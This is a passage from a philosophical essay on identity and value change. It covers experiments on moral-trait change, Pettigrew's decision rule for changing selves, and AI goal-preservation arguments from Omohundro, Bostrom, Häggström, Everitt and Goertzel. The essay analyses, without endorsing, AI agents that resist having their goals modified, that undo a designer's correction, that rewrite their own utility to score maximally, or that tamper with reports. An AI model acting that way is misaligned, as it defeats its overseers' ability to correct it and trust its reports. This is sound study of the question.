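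The same asymmetry occurs with things that have no character. Knobe describes an experiment by Julian De Freitas and colleagues about a physics paper called "Atom Dynamics", which its authors revise. Participants were more willing to say that the paper was no longer really "Atom Dynamics" if the revision removed the good parts than if it removed the bad ones. The researchers found similar results for a university, a nation and a rock band. If these results are right, an explanation of what people say about Phineas should probably not depend on anything specific to persons.

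Knobe's account also predicts that saying "he is not really Phineas" will have little effect on what people think Phineas is owed. The best evidence for this comes from a study by Brian Earp, Stephen Latham and Kevin Tobia. In it, a woman called Robin signs an instruction that doctors should not resuscitate her in certain conditions. She then develops dementia, which removes either her good traits or her bad ones, and later falls ill in the way the instruction describes. Participants were no less willing to have doctors follow the instruction when she had lost her good traits than when she had lost her bad ones. However, *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics* presents an experiment suggesting that the direction of a change can affect some judgements of this kind.

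Knobe's account is close to the weak constitutive view. But on the weak view, cruel Phineas is the sort of agent he is because of his commitment to hurting people, while on Knobe's account, someone's true self can be one he has never shown. People who think cruel Phineas was good deep down are not basing this on his commitments.

### Changes people expect

In most of these experiments, participants judge somebody else. Sarah Molouki and Daniel Bartels instead asked people to imagine that some of their own characteristics had improved, worsened or simply changed, and to rate how much they would still be themselves. Moral characteristics again mattered most, followed by personality. Improvements of any kind hardly lowered the ratings.

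When the instructions said only that something would change, the answers were much like those given when the instructions said it would get worse. Participants may have imagined a decline unprompted. This may also have happened in the experiments by Heiphetz and her colleagues, since a person who thinks murder is wrong can hardly see a new opinion about it as an improvement.

Molouki and Bartels then had each participant choose, from a list of forty characteristics, the ones she most expected to improve, to stay the same or to get worse. Getting worse was the most disruptive to the sense of self overall, but expectations mattered too. If someone expected to become more patient, staying impatient would make her feel less like herself than improving would. If she expected her patience to stay the same, even an improvement would be somewhat disruptive. The results were similar when they asked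 about desires instead of expectations.

The idea of a good true self can't easily explain this on its own, because it implies that an unexpected improvement should be as welcome as any other. A better explanation is that people's idea of themselves includes a rough plan for how they will develop. Ruth expected to die a Catholic, so even someone who thinks she is wiser without her faith should expect her to find the change strange, at least for a while. The opera student in Callard's example, by contrast, expects to change, and might feel less like himself if he never came to enjoy Wagner.

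### Features that cause other features

Stephanie Chen, Oleg Urminsky and Daniel Bartels (2016) proposed that a feature matters to someone's identity if it has many causal links to her other features, a property they call causal centrality. This explanation does not mention morality. To measure causal centrality, they gave participants a list of features, such as memories, moral qualities and personality traits, asked which of them caused which others, and scored each feature by how many of these links it had. Participants also judged how much a change in each feature would disrupt the person's identity. They judged changes to more central features to be more disruptive, both for themselves and for other people. The result was similar when the researchers specified the causal links themselves.

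Suppose Ruth's sister thinks Ruth's faith led her to stay in her marriage, give away a tenth of her income and join the choir, and sees no other connections. Faith then has three links and the choir has one, so the sister should think that losing the faith changed Ruth much more than leaving the choir did. Ruth's husband thinks she joined the choir because she likes singing and stayed in the marriage for his sake. He links her faith only to her giving, so he should think that losing it changed her less than her sister does.

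Of the explanations here, this one is closest to the idea that a core belief is one on which much else in the agent depends. It also gives people something to be right or wrong about, since whether Ruth stayed in her marriage because of her faith does not depend on whether anyone approves of it. It could explain part of the moral self effect too, if people think that a person's conscience influences most of what he does. It is less helpful in explaining the case of Phineas. Kindness and cruelty presumably affect a man's life to about the same extent, so causal centrality gives no reason to expect people to judge gaining one differently from gaining the other.

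### Intuitions as evidence

Tobia thinks his results leave philosophers with a choice. If the direction of a change, for better or worse, doesn't affect whether a person survives it, then people's intuitions about Gage and the young Russian depend partly on something irrelevant and are poor evidence about survival. If direction does matter, then whether a person survives depends partly on whether he gets better or worse. The second option has strange results. If the cruel Gage were a new person, it would seem that he didn't owe the old Gage's taxes and wasn't the son of the old Gage's mother.

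Tobia uses an example from Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon*, in which surgery makes Charlie Gordon, a man with an intellectual disability, exceptionally intelligent, and then the effect wears off. Readers tend to see the first change as Charlie becoming more fully himself and the second as a kind of death. If both reactions were literally true, the Charlie at the end would be a different person from the Charlie at the beginning, even though the two are very similar.

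The strong constitutive view does not distinguish between good and bad commitments. A cruel man who becomes kind has lost his old commitments as completely as a kind man who becomes cruel, so a philosopher who cites the "no longer Gage" intuition to support this view should expect people to have the same intuition about both men. But people are less inclined to have it about the man who becomes kind. The philosopher could restrict the view to good commitments, but she would then need to explain why bad ones cannot constitute an agent, when people plainly act on them.

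The intuitions give the weak view more support, since people consistently treat moral traits and beliefs as more important to who someone is than most of his memories or tastes. But this may partly reflect what the people judging care about. *Investigating the Moral Self*, a summary of a research project, reports that people who score higher on a measure of psychopathy give less extra weight to morality when they judge identity, and sometimes none. Someone choosing a friend or a business partner has good reason to consider honesty first, and might do so even if honesty were no deeper a part of the person than a sense of humour.

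Better evidence for the strong view would come from people who counted two agents in Phineas's story, whichever way he changed, and thought the second should not be held responsible for what the first had done. About one in thirteen of the participants Schwenkler and his colleagues included in their analysis counted two agents. It would be worth asking those participants which agent owns the money in Phineas's bank account.

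## Whether a rational agent would let its values be changed

Phineas did not choose his accident and Ruth did not set out to lose her faith, but people sometimes choose things that they know are likely to change their values, such as having a child. They then have to decide whether to judge the choice by the values they have now or by those they will have afterwards. Theorists of artificial agents have asked a similar question about machines that could rewrite their own goals, and they usually answer that such a machine would resist the change. This would support the strong constitutive view if the machine resisted because it would otherwise cease to exist.

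### Present values or future values

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew describes Aneri, who can either train as a police officer or work for her local council as a conservation officer. Conservation work would give her some room to make her own decisions, but police work would give her very little, and with her present values she would find that frustrating. But people tend to take on values that suit their jobs, so she expects that she would come to care more about conformity if she joined the police. Police work would then suit her very slightly better than conservation work would suit her with her present values.

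According to decision theory, Aneri should choose the option with the highest expected utility. It is less clear whether she should measure that utility by her current values or by the values she will have in ten years.

The philosopher L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), calls an experience personally transformative if it changes a person's values, and epistemically transformative if it teaches them something they could not have learned otherwise, such as what it is like to be a parent. Edna Ullmann-Margalit calls choices that lead to new values "big decisions". Pettigrew's summary of the problem, *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), gives emigration as another example, because people's values tend to shift towards those of the society they join.

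If Aneri considers only her present values, she should turn down the police job. But that ignores the person who would do the job for thirty years and like it. By the same reasoning, the opera student in Callard's example might as well stay at home.

Considering only future values leads to worse results, because every option can be a mistake by the values the agent would have after choosing it. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Cheragh, has been planning a great novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards, and the finished book would meet her present standards but not the higher ones. If she writes it, she will wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't, she will keep her present standards, know that the book would have met them, and wish she had written it.

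Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. A child she conceived now would very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, but if she waits three months there will be no such risk. She would much rather wait. But if she conceives now, she will love that child and would not exchange them for any other, including the healthy one she could have had. She can predict that she will be glad she didn't wait, but not waiting still seems wrong.

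Pettigrew also discusses a worry that Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised about nudges, which steer people towards a choice without forcing them. If a nudge changes someone's values, they may approve of the nudge afterwards only because of that change. The pacifist who took the recruiter's pill would presumably approve of it afterwards, but nobody would think his approval settled whether the recruiter had wronged him.

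### A committee of selves

Pettigrew proposes that a person facing such a choice should think of herself as a group of past, present and future selves. Her present self makes decisions for the group but will soon hand that power to a later self. Since the later selves have to live with what she decides, she should give their values some weight. She may also owe something to past selves whose sacrifices she now benefits from.

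The rule is to take a weighted average:

Overall utility of an outcome = the sum, over all the selves, of (weight of that self) × (utility of the outcome to that self)

The weights add up to 1. She then multiplies each outcome's overall utility by the probability she now gives it, and chooses the option with the highest total. Pettigrew averages the selves' utilities but not their probabilities. All her selves want true beliefs, so they cannot complain that she relies on her own estimate if she has used everything she knows about what they believe. They could complain if she considered only her own present wants.

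We can apply this to Aneri with invented numbers. Suppose conservation work has a utility of 8 for her now, and still 8 later, because that job would not change her values. Police work has a utility of 3 for her now and 9 for the self she would become. If her present self has a weight of *w* and her later self has the rest, the overall utility of police work is:

3*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 6*w*

This is more than 8 only if *w* is less than one sixth. With equal weights, police work scores 6 and she should choose conservation. She could instead count a separate self for each year. If she had her present values for one year and the new ones for thirty, and every year counted equally, police work would score (3 + 30 × 9) ÷ 31, or about 8.8, and she should join the police.

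The answer therefore depends on the weights, and Pettigrew thinks rationality hardly restricts them. He does suggest that it is reasonable to give more weight to selves who are more psychologically connected, in Parfit's sense, to the present one. Susanne Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that this leaves people with little guidance. Her example is Pettigrew's Fernando, who can irrevocably sign away a tenth of his future pension to charity. Like the young Russian, he expects to be less generous later. In the version Burri quotes, he will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Giving more weight to closer selves favors signing.

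Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants portraits now but expects to prefer charity when she retires. By the same reasoning, Fernanda should make sure she gets the portraits. Burri thinks one could reasonably argue that Fernanda's later values should have more weight because they are morally better, and nothing in Pettigrew's rule forbids this. Burri is right that the rule does not settle the decision for anyone, though she doubts that any decision theory could do much better. Aneri can still use the rule to work out what she would have to believe in order to join the police. If she thinks of herself as one self now and one later, she would have to give the later self more than five sixths of the total weight.

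Aneri also has to put her present 3 and her future 9 on the same scale, and some philosophers doubt that anyone can compare the utilities of different selves. Pettigrew admits that his rule's recommendation can depend on how finely the person describes the outcomes. He replies that she should describe them finely enough to include everything that any of her selves will ever care about. If Paul is right about epistemically transformative experiences, Aneri may not be able to find out what all those things are before she joins.

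### The argument for goal preservation

The literature on artificial agents mostly assumes that an agent judges everything, including changes to its own goals, by the goals it has now. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost all sufficiently advanced systems would then protect their utility functions from modification. He called this a drive, by which he meant a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave a similar argument and called the tendency "goal-content integrity". Their reasoning can be set out in six steps:

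1. An agent has a final goal that concerns the future.
2. How far the world meets that goal depends partly on what the agent does later.
3. The agent will do more for the goal later if it still has the goal then.
4. So if its goal changes, the world will probably meet the present goal less well.
5. The agent judges its options by its present goal.
6. So, other things being equal, the agent has a reason to prevent the change.

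Bostrom points out that this applies only to final goals. An agent should be ready to drop an instrumental goal as soon as it learns of a better means, as the delivery program did when it sent the van the long way round.

Omohundro illustrates the argument in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk about the paper, with an agent that loves books. If a malicious arsonist persuaded the agent to adopt the goal of burning books, it would work against its original goal. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he considers a less dramatic change to a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. The robot would resist an attempt to make it value checkers as well, because valuing checkers would lead it to play less chess.

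Omohundro also expects such a system to examine itself closely. Its programmers may have left its goals implicit in some complicated algorithm. If the system expects its later versions to modify themselves too, it should first work out its present goals and write them down clearly, so that the later versions can preserve them.

The argument works for some human choices. If a doctor had offered Ruth a pill last autumn that would remove her faith, she would have refused it, because she wanted to be close to God and the woman who woke up would not have tried to be. But people don't guard their values nearly as carefully as Omohundro's robot would. Bostrom thinks this may often be because we don't know exactly what our final goals are. He also mentions people who decide to have a child and expect to value the child later in a way they don't yet. Perhaps they already want to become someone who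 cares about another person for that person's sake, or want the experiences and place in society that come with the new values.

### Whether a better goal could persuade the agent

Step 5 is the most open to dispute. Pettigrew denies that Aneri has to judge by her present values alone. Similarly, the evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked the mathematician Olle Häggström why a very intelligent machine could not see that its goal was silly. Häggström repeats his answer in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021).

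Häggström imagines a superintelligent agent whose goal is to maximize the production of paperclips. Something prompts it to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It needs a standard to compare the two, and the only one it has so far is the number of paperclips. Switching to ecosystems would usually result in fewer paperclips, so it concludes that paperclips are the better goal. On this account, the agent would almost never change its goals, however much it thought about them.

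Häggström says that if the agent switched because it found ecosystems more worthwhile, its goal was never simply to maximize paperclips. It must have been something like making paperclips until it found a goal that was worthier by some deeper measure. This explanation is consistent, but like the suggestion that Ruth only ever wanted comfort, it would fit any behavior. We can therefore use the argument to make firm predictions only about agents whose final goals we can identify beforehand. Häggström takes seriously the possibility that objective moral facts could change an agent's goals, but he does not think this defeats the argument.

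The participants in *‘Theories of Values’ and ‘Theories of Agents’* disagree about how widely the argument applies. One of them thinks that expected utility theory gives only a static picture of an agent, and that it does not apply even to grown agents with supposedly settled values, because adults keep meeting things they have never formed an attitude towards. If that is right, an agent like Ruth may have no complete utility function to protect, though she still has particular values she would not want a doctor to remove.

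### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, formalized Omohundro's argument and found that it fails for some agents. In their model, an agent takes an action and receives information at each step. With each action, it can also choose its policy (its rule for selecting actions) or its utility function for the next step.

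The utility function gives each step a number from 0 to 1. Each step counts γ times as much as the one before it, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The total value of a future is therefore at most 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), which it reaches if every step has a utility of 1.

An agent that might change itself can evaluate a future using either its present utility function or the one it will have by then. It can also predict its later behaviour from either its present policy or the one it will have after the change. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent that differ in which utility function and policy they use.

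| Agent | Utility function it uses | Policy it predicts from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have at that time | Either | It has an incentive to change its goal |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present one | It is indifferent, and may change its goal by accident |
| Realistic | Its present one | The one it will have after the change | It makes only changes that still serve its present goal |

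One example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for legal moves and wins. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. For a hedonistic agent, typing this command is an optimal choice, because every future then has the highest possible value. The agent no longer needs to play well. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score and becomes hard to stop. Alternatively, it may not mind if someone shuts it down.

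An ignorant agent is indifferent to typing the command because it assumes it will play the same moves either way. A realistic agent predicts that it would play badly after typing the command, which is worse by its current standard, so it does not type the command.

Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents do well by their original utility function, since this is what the agents' value function measures. They also prove that if the agent's first policy is optimal, every later policy it adopts will choose optimally by the original utility function in the situations it actually reaches. Bill Hibbard had proved in 2012 that such an agent has at least one optimal policy that never modifies itself, which left open whether other optimal policies might do something worse. The newer result covers all optimal policies, including those that choose arbitrarily between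 equally good options.

### An offer of staples

Suppose an agent makes 80 paperclips a day, and its utility for a day is the number of paperclips made that day divided by 100. Each day counts 90% as much as the one before. A constant daily utility then adds up to ten times that utility, because 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

An engineer offers to replace the agent's goal overnight with a similar one about staples. If the agent accepts, it will make 90 staples a day, and 5 paperclips from leftover wire.

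The hedonistic agent scores each future by the goal it would have in that future. Keeping the paperclip goal gives 10 × 0.8 = 8, and switching gives 10 × 0.9 = 9, so it switches. If the engineer offered a goal that any day would satisfy, that goal would score 10, and the agent would prefer it to the other two.

The ignorant agent counts paperclips and assumes it will go on making 80 a day whatever its goal is. Keeping its goal and changing it therefore both score 8, so it has no reason to prefer either. But if it changes its goal, the paperclips it actually makes will be worth only 0.5 by its present goal.

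The realistic agent also counts paperclips, but it predicts that it would make 5 paperclips a day after switching. Switching scores 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, so it refuses.

| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 9 | Switch |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | Either |
| Realistic | 8 | 0.5 | Keep |

The hedonistic agent resembles someone who follows Pettigrew's rule and gives her future selves all the weight. By that standard, Deborah would have nothing to regret in conceiving now, and Aneri should join the police. A realistic agent gives its future selves no weight, but it is hard to believe that a person should always do the same. Everitt and colleagues don't claim that a person should. They measure an agent's performance by its original utility function because they assume that this function captures what its designers want. That assumption doesn't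 apply to Aneri, since nobody designed her to be a conservation officer.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that agents know exactly how each of their actions will modify them. Everitt and colleagues consider relaxing this assumption an important next step. They also exaggerate the agent's powers by letting it make any modification at any time. This strengthens their positive result, since an agent that refrains when it can do anything should also refrain when it can do less. They do not consider other people changing the agent, or an agent that interferes with the information it receives. A realistic chess player would leave its utility function alone but might still tamper with the chess program to make it report a win.

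Each goal in the model is also a single function that one action can replace. This may not be true of an agent whose other parts would rebuild a deleted goal, a property that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel calls goal possession.

The most important assumption here is "modification independence", which has two parts. The agent's utility function must not depend on whether it has modified itself, so it cannot value having one goal rather than another. Its beliefs must not depend on this either, so it never expects the world to respond to it differently because its goals have changed.

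Suppose the engineer now adds that if the agent accepts the staple goal, a second machine will make 90 paperclips a day. With the 5 from leftover wire, that makes 95, so switching scores 9.5 and refusing scores 8. A realistic agent would accept. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the second machine appears only if the agent changes its goal, and the assumption rules out such effects. But the theorem therefore doesn't apply to agents in a world where others respond to what those agents want.

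Even when the theorem applies, it may describe a problem for the designers. If they gave the agent the wrong utility function, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant the agent to learn its values gradually by changing its utility function, it may modify itself to stop learning and keep the values it started with.

### When giving up a goal serves it

Bostrom lists four kinds of situation in which an agent may intentionally change its final goals:

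- *Social signalling.* An agent may miss out on good deals if others cannot trust it to keep its side. It could adopt honouring its commitments as a final goal, and let them verify that it has done so.
- *Social preferences.* Others may care what the agent's goals are, and it may change them to please or to frustrate those others.
- *Preferences about its own goals.* An agent may have the final goal of becoming the kind of agent that compassion moves.
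- *Storage costs.* If part of a utility function takes up a lot of memory and will almost certainly never matter, the agent may delete it. A paperclip agent that never expects to leave Earth could forget what it thinks of paperclips on Mars.

Human examples of the third kind are easy to find. Pettigrew's Giang values seriousness and thinks joking is a waste of time, but he would like to value frivolity a little more. He could do this by spending time with his friend Gail, who has the balance he wants. His present values include a view about what his values should be, so they favour the change.

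Omohundro's own exceptions are similar. In one, which he credits to Carl Shulman, an agent makes itself value retribution against anyone who harms it, even when retaliating leaves it worse off, and shows others that it has done so, which makes them less likely to harm it. He also suggests that a system that has become poor might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and that one that is losing a war might accept new goals that preserve some of its old ones because it would otherwise be destroyed. In *‘Theories of Values’ and ‘Theories of Agents’*, one participant describes two agents with conflicting preferences that each move some way towards the other's because fighting would leave both worse off.

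These changes have to be real to work, because others who could inspect the agent's utility function would see if it were only pretending to value its commitments. So once it has changed, the agent will keep a promise even when breaking it would produce more paperclips. It adopted the new goal because of the old one, but the old one no longer controls what it does.

In Häggström's case, the change is much larger. A more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures the paperclip maximizer and can read its final goal from its source code. The captor orders the paperclip maximizer to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the captive refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If the captive obeys, the captor will make and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Mount Kebnekaise, and the two will work together to preserve ecosystems everywhere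 else.

The paperclip maximizer compares how many paperclips would result from each choice, and gives up its goal of making paperclips because doing so would result in more of them. The same reasoning would ordinarily lead it to refuse such a change.

Häggström says that this works on the two classical accounts of rational choice, causal and evidential decision theory. It doesn't seem to work on functional decision theory, a newer and more controversial account meant partly to protect agents from blackmail. A captor has little to gain from threatening an agent that it knows will refuse. But the theories disagree here about how to respond to threats, and an agent that refused for this reason would still be trying to get as many paperclips as it could.

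### Survival reasons and success reasons

An agent could resist a change of goals because it thinks it would cease to exist (a survival reason) or because its present goals would fare worse (a success reason). The argument for goal preservation uses only success reasons. According to the argument, whatever acts after the change, whether the same agent or a successor, will do less for the present goal. None of its six steps is the claim that an agent with a new goal would be a different agent.

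Two further offers to the paperclip agent show how much these reasons can differ. Suppose the engineer proposes to delete it and install an unrelated program that has the same goal and makes 90 paperclips a day. This scores 9 against 8, so the agent should agree to be deleted. If he instead proposes to change only its goal, as he did with the staples, it should refuse, even if it is certain that it would survive. In practice, an agent might be wary of the replacement because, as Omohundro says, it can be surer of its own commitment to its goal than of anyone else's.

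Survival gives an agent a reason to keep its values only if the agent also cares about surviving. Humans generally do, but Bostrom points out that designers could build an artificial agent that values its own existence only as a means to other ends. For such an agent, he thinks, keeping its final goals is in a sense more fundamental than survival.

Bostrom comes close to the constitutive view at one point. He imagines software agents that can copy themselves, exchange memories and redesign their personalities, and suggests that for some purposes it might be better to distinguish them by their final values than by their bodies or memories. Keeping the same goals would then be a key part of surviving. But he makes this suggestion after arguing that agents have reason to protect their goals, and that argument does not depend on it. If we decide to count agents by their goals, it follows trivially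 that no agent survives a change of goal.

The table shows which reasons apply to an agent that does value its own survival.

| | Its present goals would fare worse | Its present goals would fare better |
|---|---|---|
| **It would be the same agent afterwards** | Success reason to refuse | Success reason to accept |
| **It would be a different agent afterwards** | Survival reason and success reason to refuse | Survival reason to refuse, success reason to accept |

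The pacifist can illustrate all four. Suppose the recruiter offers him the pill openly. If he thinks he would wake up as the same man with different opinions, he has no survival reason to refuse, but he has a good success reason, since he would then go to war. If he believes the strong constitutive view, he has both reasons.

Then suppose the recruiter promises to discharge a thousand soldiers if the pacifist takes the pill. The pacifist wants as little killing as possible, and taking the pill would now probably bring that about. If he expects to survive the change, his present values give him no reason to refuse. If he thinks the pill would end him, he has to weigh his life against his cause, as people sometimes do without any theory of personal identity. Häggström's paperclip maximizer would find this choice easier, because it doesn't value its own survival for its own sake.

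Resistance to a change of values is therefore poor evidence for the strong view. A realistic agent would refuse a change that led it to make staples, whether or not it would still be the same agent afterward. Parfit's young Russian says that losing his ideals would be the end of him, but he also wants the peasants to have the land, and that alone would explain why he signs the document. An agent would give better evidence that it was protecting its existence if it refused a change that it knew would serve its present goals, provided those goals did not require it to stay as it was.

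That last condition matters because many human values are partly about the person who holds them. A mother might refuse a pill that made her stop loving her son, even if taking it would pay for his medical treatment. She may want him to be well and also want to be someone who loves him, and the pill would help only with the first. She could refuse for this reason without thinking that she would cease to exist.

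Success reasons depend on identity when the goal is about the agent himself. Perhaps the pacifist wants never to kill anyone himself, rather than to minimize killing in general. He would then need to know whether the man who enlists tomorrow would be him. On the strong view it would be someone else, so the pacifist could take the pill and never break his rule, though few pacifists would find this reassuring.

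## What happens when the goals of an artificial system are changed

The delivery program did not resist when the engineer replaced its goal, and nothing in it later restored the old one. The first fact does not imply the second, since another agent might let someone delete its goal without protest and still be pursuing that goal a week later, because years of pursuing it had shaped everything else about the agent.

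### Deleting the statement of a goal

In *Goals That Grow Back*, a post he wrote at a 2026 conference on artificial general intelligence, Goertzel proposes testing whether a system really has a goal by deleting the statement of the goal, wherever the system keeps it, and seeing whether the system rebuilds it. He distinguishes three increasingly strong ways of having a goal.

| The goal is | What this requires | Example |
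|---|---|---|
| Stored | A sentence expressing the goal exists somewhere in the system | The line in the delivery program's configuration file |
| Stable | The system's deliberate changes to itself do not drift away from the goal | The realistic paperclip agent, which refuses the staples |
| Possessed | If someone deletes the statement, the rest of the system rebuilds a roughly equivalent goal that controls behaviour again | An honest person's honesty |

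Goertzel gives the example of an honest person, who notices when others deceive her, finds evasion tiring, and remembers what she has lost by lying. Nobody stores honesty as a sentence in her head, and if this person somehow lost the explicit thought that honesty matters, these habits and memories would probably lead her back to it.

Jouffroy was in the opposite position before he noticed that he had lost his faith. His Christianity was stored but no longer possessed, in that little in him would have restored it if he had stopped calling himself a Christian.

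Goertzel thinks most present AI systems only store their goals. A language model, a program trained to continue text, often gets its goal from its prompt (the text it receives before it answers) and could usually pursue the opposite goal just as well. He says much the same of systems trained with rewards, because an engineer could replace the reward and leave the network as it was.

That seems too quick, because the habits produced by training remain in the model's weights after the rewards stop. A model trained to be polite will generally stay polite if someone deletes "be polite" from its prompt. This doesn't show that the model would recover its politeness if those weights were damaged, and Goertzel's test is about recovery.

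A system possesses a goal when much else in the system would restore it if it were lost. This differs from the other kinds of depth discussed so far, such as that of a core belief, which much else depends on. Everything the delivery program did depended on its goal of minimizing cost, but nothing in the program would have rebuilt that goal. An entrenched belief, too, might not return once the agent had given it up.

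### How far a system is from its goal

To make possession measurable, Goertzel imagines a dial showing how far a system is from having its goal securely. At zero, the goal fully controls what the system does. The reading rises as memories that support the goal go missing, or as the goal loses its connection to decisions. A system possesses the goal if two conditions hold:

1. The system's ordinary operation, such as thinking and tidying its memory, keeps bringing the reading down.
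2. Damage raises the reading only in proportion to how much damage there is, so no small injury can throw the system far off course.

A series of small changes can still add up under these conditions, depending on whether repair between changes lowers the reading by more than the next change raises it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, two systems start at a distance of zero and each change adds 0.2. In one system, repair halves the distance before the next change. In the other, repair removes 0.1, or all of the distance if it is less than 0.1.

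| Distance just after change number | Repair halves the distance | Repair removes 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.399 | 1.0 |
| 100 | just under 0.4 | 10.1 |

The first system's distance never exceeds 0.4, because each change halves a distance of at most 0.4 and then adds 0.2. The second system's distance grows by 0.1 with every change after the first, without limit. If a distance of 1 meant that the goal no longer controlled anything, the second system would lose its goal at the ninth change. Both systems are at the same distance after two changes, and each later change looks as harmless as the first.

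A system with more time to repair itself can tolerate larger changes. If the first system had twice as long between changes, and so halved its distance twice before each one, each change could add 0.3 without the distance ever exceeding 0.4. Goertzel therefore thinks that the conflict between keeping one's values and remaining open to change depends partly on how the changes are scheduled.

Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, described goals about goals. Some were meant to keep a system's goals stable as it modified itself, and others to control how fast they evolved. In the stricter version, each deliberate modification had to bring the system closer to its intended goals. His later proposal requires only that each modification keep its disruption below a known limit, provided there is enough repair between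 modifications.

Goertzel argues that a system needs both a checkpoint for deliberate modifications and a web of memories from which a goal can be rebuilt. Without the web, forgetting and quiet tampering gradually weaken the goal even if the checkpoint is in place, while a system with only the web can lose its goal through one approved modification that is too large. His argument goes beyond the theorem about realistic agents, which covers only changes that an agent chooses.

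He also describes how to measure possession. An engineer would copy a system into a sandbox, delete the statement of a goal, erase some of the supporting memories, and record how long the goal took to return. Repeating this with different amounts of damage would show how much the goal can withstand. Goertzel thinks agents built on his OmegaClaw design can possess goals because their goals pervade their long-term memory. But he infers this from how the agents work. He announces experiments in the post but reports none, and he does not seem to have published results since.

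An outsider should probably run those experiments. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel describes an OmegaClaw agent that tried to audit seven of its beliefs about itself and missed exaggerations that emerged only when a colleague challenged it. The story is weak evidence because much of it comes from the agent, and the number of exaggerations the colleague caught is five in one place and two in another.

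### Repairing what someone meant to correct

A reader commenting on Goertzel's post raised the serious objection that the dial shows when a system has moved away from its goal, but not whether the movement was damage or a justified correction. A system that thoroughly held a bad goal might therefore treat the correction as damage and undo it.

Suppose the wholesaler discovers that its program has been cutting costs by booking drivers for fourteen hours without a break, and the engineer adds a limit of nine hours. A program that still had its old goal might find thousands of records in which long shifts had saved money, infer that it was supposed to book them, and soon do so again, though nothing would have gone wrong by the standard of the dial.

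Goertzel wants goals to be able to change, but not by accident or without thought. At eighteen he was sure that he would never have children, and he now has five. His checkpoint could in principle accept the engineer's correction and direct the repair process toward the new goal. But as he describes it, the checkpoint compares how disruptive a change is with how much repair the system can manage. It does not assess whether the new goal is better, so someone still has to decide that.

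The same disagreement can arise about a person. Ruth's priest might see her loss of faith as something to recover from, like a broken leg, and tell her to keep coming to Mass until her faith returns. Her divorced friend thinks Ruth has finally got something right, and would see the priest's advice as undoing it.

A second reader pointed out that repairing one value may weaken another when the two compete for the same resources. A system with many values might then never return to its starting point, and it is not obvious that the starting point deserves special status.

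### Which part of a language model is the agent

So far it has been clear enough what had the goal. Suppose now that the wholesaler replaces the delivery program with a language model that keeps notes on its customers and uses the booking software. There are at least four candidates for the agent:

- *The weights*, the numbers that training fixes. Thousands of conversations may use the same weights at once.
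- *The trained character*, the pattern of values and manner that appears in those conversations. A similar character could perhaps exist in different weights.
- *The instance*, a single run of the model, which may last for only one conversation.
- *The model with its memory and tools*, which could continue through the replacement of the model itself, much as a firm continues through a change of staff.

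One event can replace the agent on one of these answers and modify it on another.

| Event | Weights | Character | Instance | Model with memory and tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer opens a new conversation | Same | Same | New agent | Same |
| An engineer edits the stated goal during a conversation | Same | Same or modified | Modified | Modified |
| An engineer erases the notes | Same | Same | Same or modified | Heavily modified |
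| Further training makes the model callous, and it restarts | New agent or modified | New agent or modified | New agent | Modified |
| The wholesaler switches to another company's model and keeps the notes | New agent | Depends on the new model | New agent | Modified |

The entries for further training depend on how the agent is defined. If it is one exact set of numbers, any training ends it, even training that corrects a spelling mistake, but if it is a set of numbers that can be updated, it survives. The strong constitutive view is about the character column, and its defenders again have to say how much change makes a different agent.

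Agents are harder to count when a system can copy itself. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up an internet connection, while consulting models from other companies. Months later, federal officers arrive because something in the group has been using a defence contractor's network. The original and its copies could count as one agent, since they started out identical, or as eighteen, since each had its own task and memory.

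Arbel and colleagues propose that the law avoid this puzzle by creating "A-corps", companies that humans own and AI systems run. An A-corp could hold property and be sued without anyone having to settle which of the eighteen systems are the same agent. Its AI managers would have a reason to share control only with systems that share their goals, so stable goals should emerge. But if the company's goals did change later, it would presumably still owe its debts, just as Ruth still owes hers.

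### Measuring whether the agent has changed

To make an agent's identity measurable, Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, define it as the set of attributes that stay within a chosen distance of their earlier values over a chosen period. The agent's identity therefore depends on which attributes an evaluator tracks, how much variation she allows, and how long she watches.

The definition has an odd consequence for the constitutive view. If the delivery program's goal changes during the period, the goal drops out of the set, so it was never part of the program's identity over that time. An agent therefore can't lose any part of its identity. Perrier and Bennett suggest that identity may instead belong to a broader class that contains both the old and new attributes. "Minimizing cost" and "delivering early" could both be ways of running deliveries, in which case the program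 kept its identity. But if the class is broad enough, any agent would keep its identity through any change.

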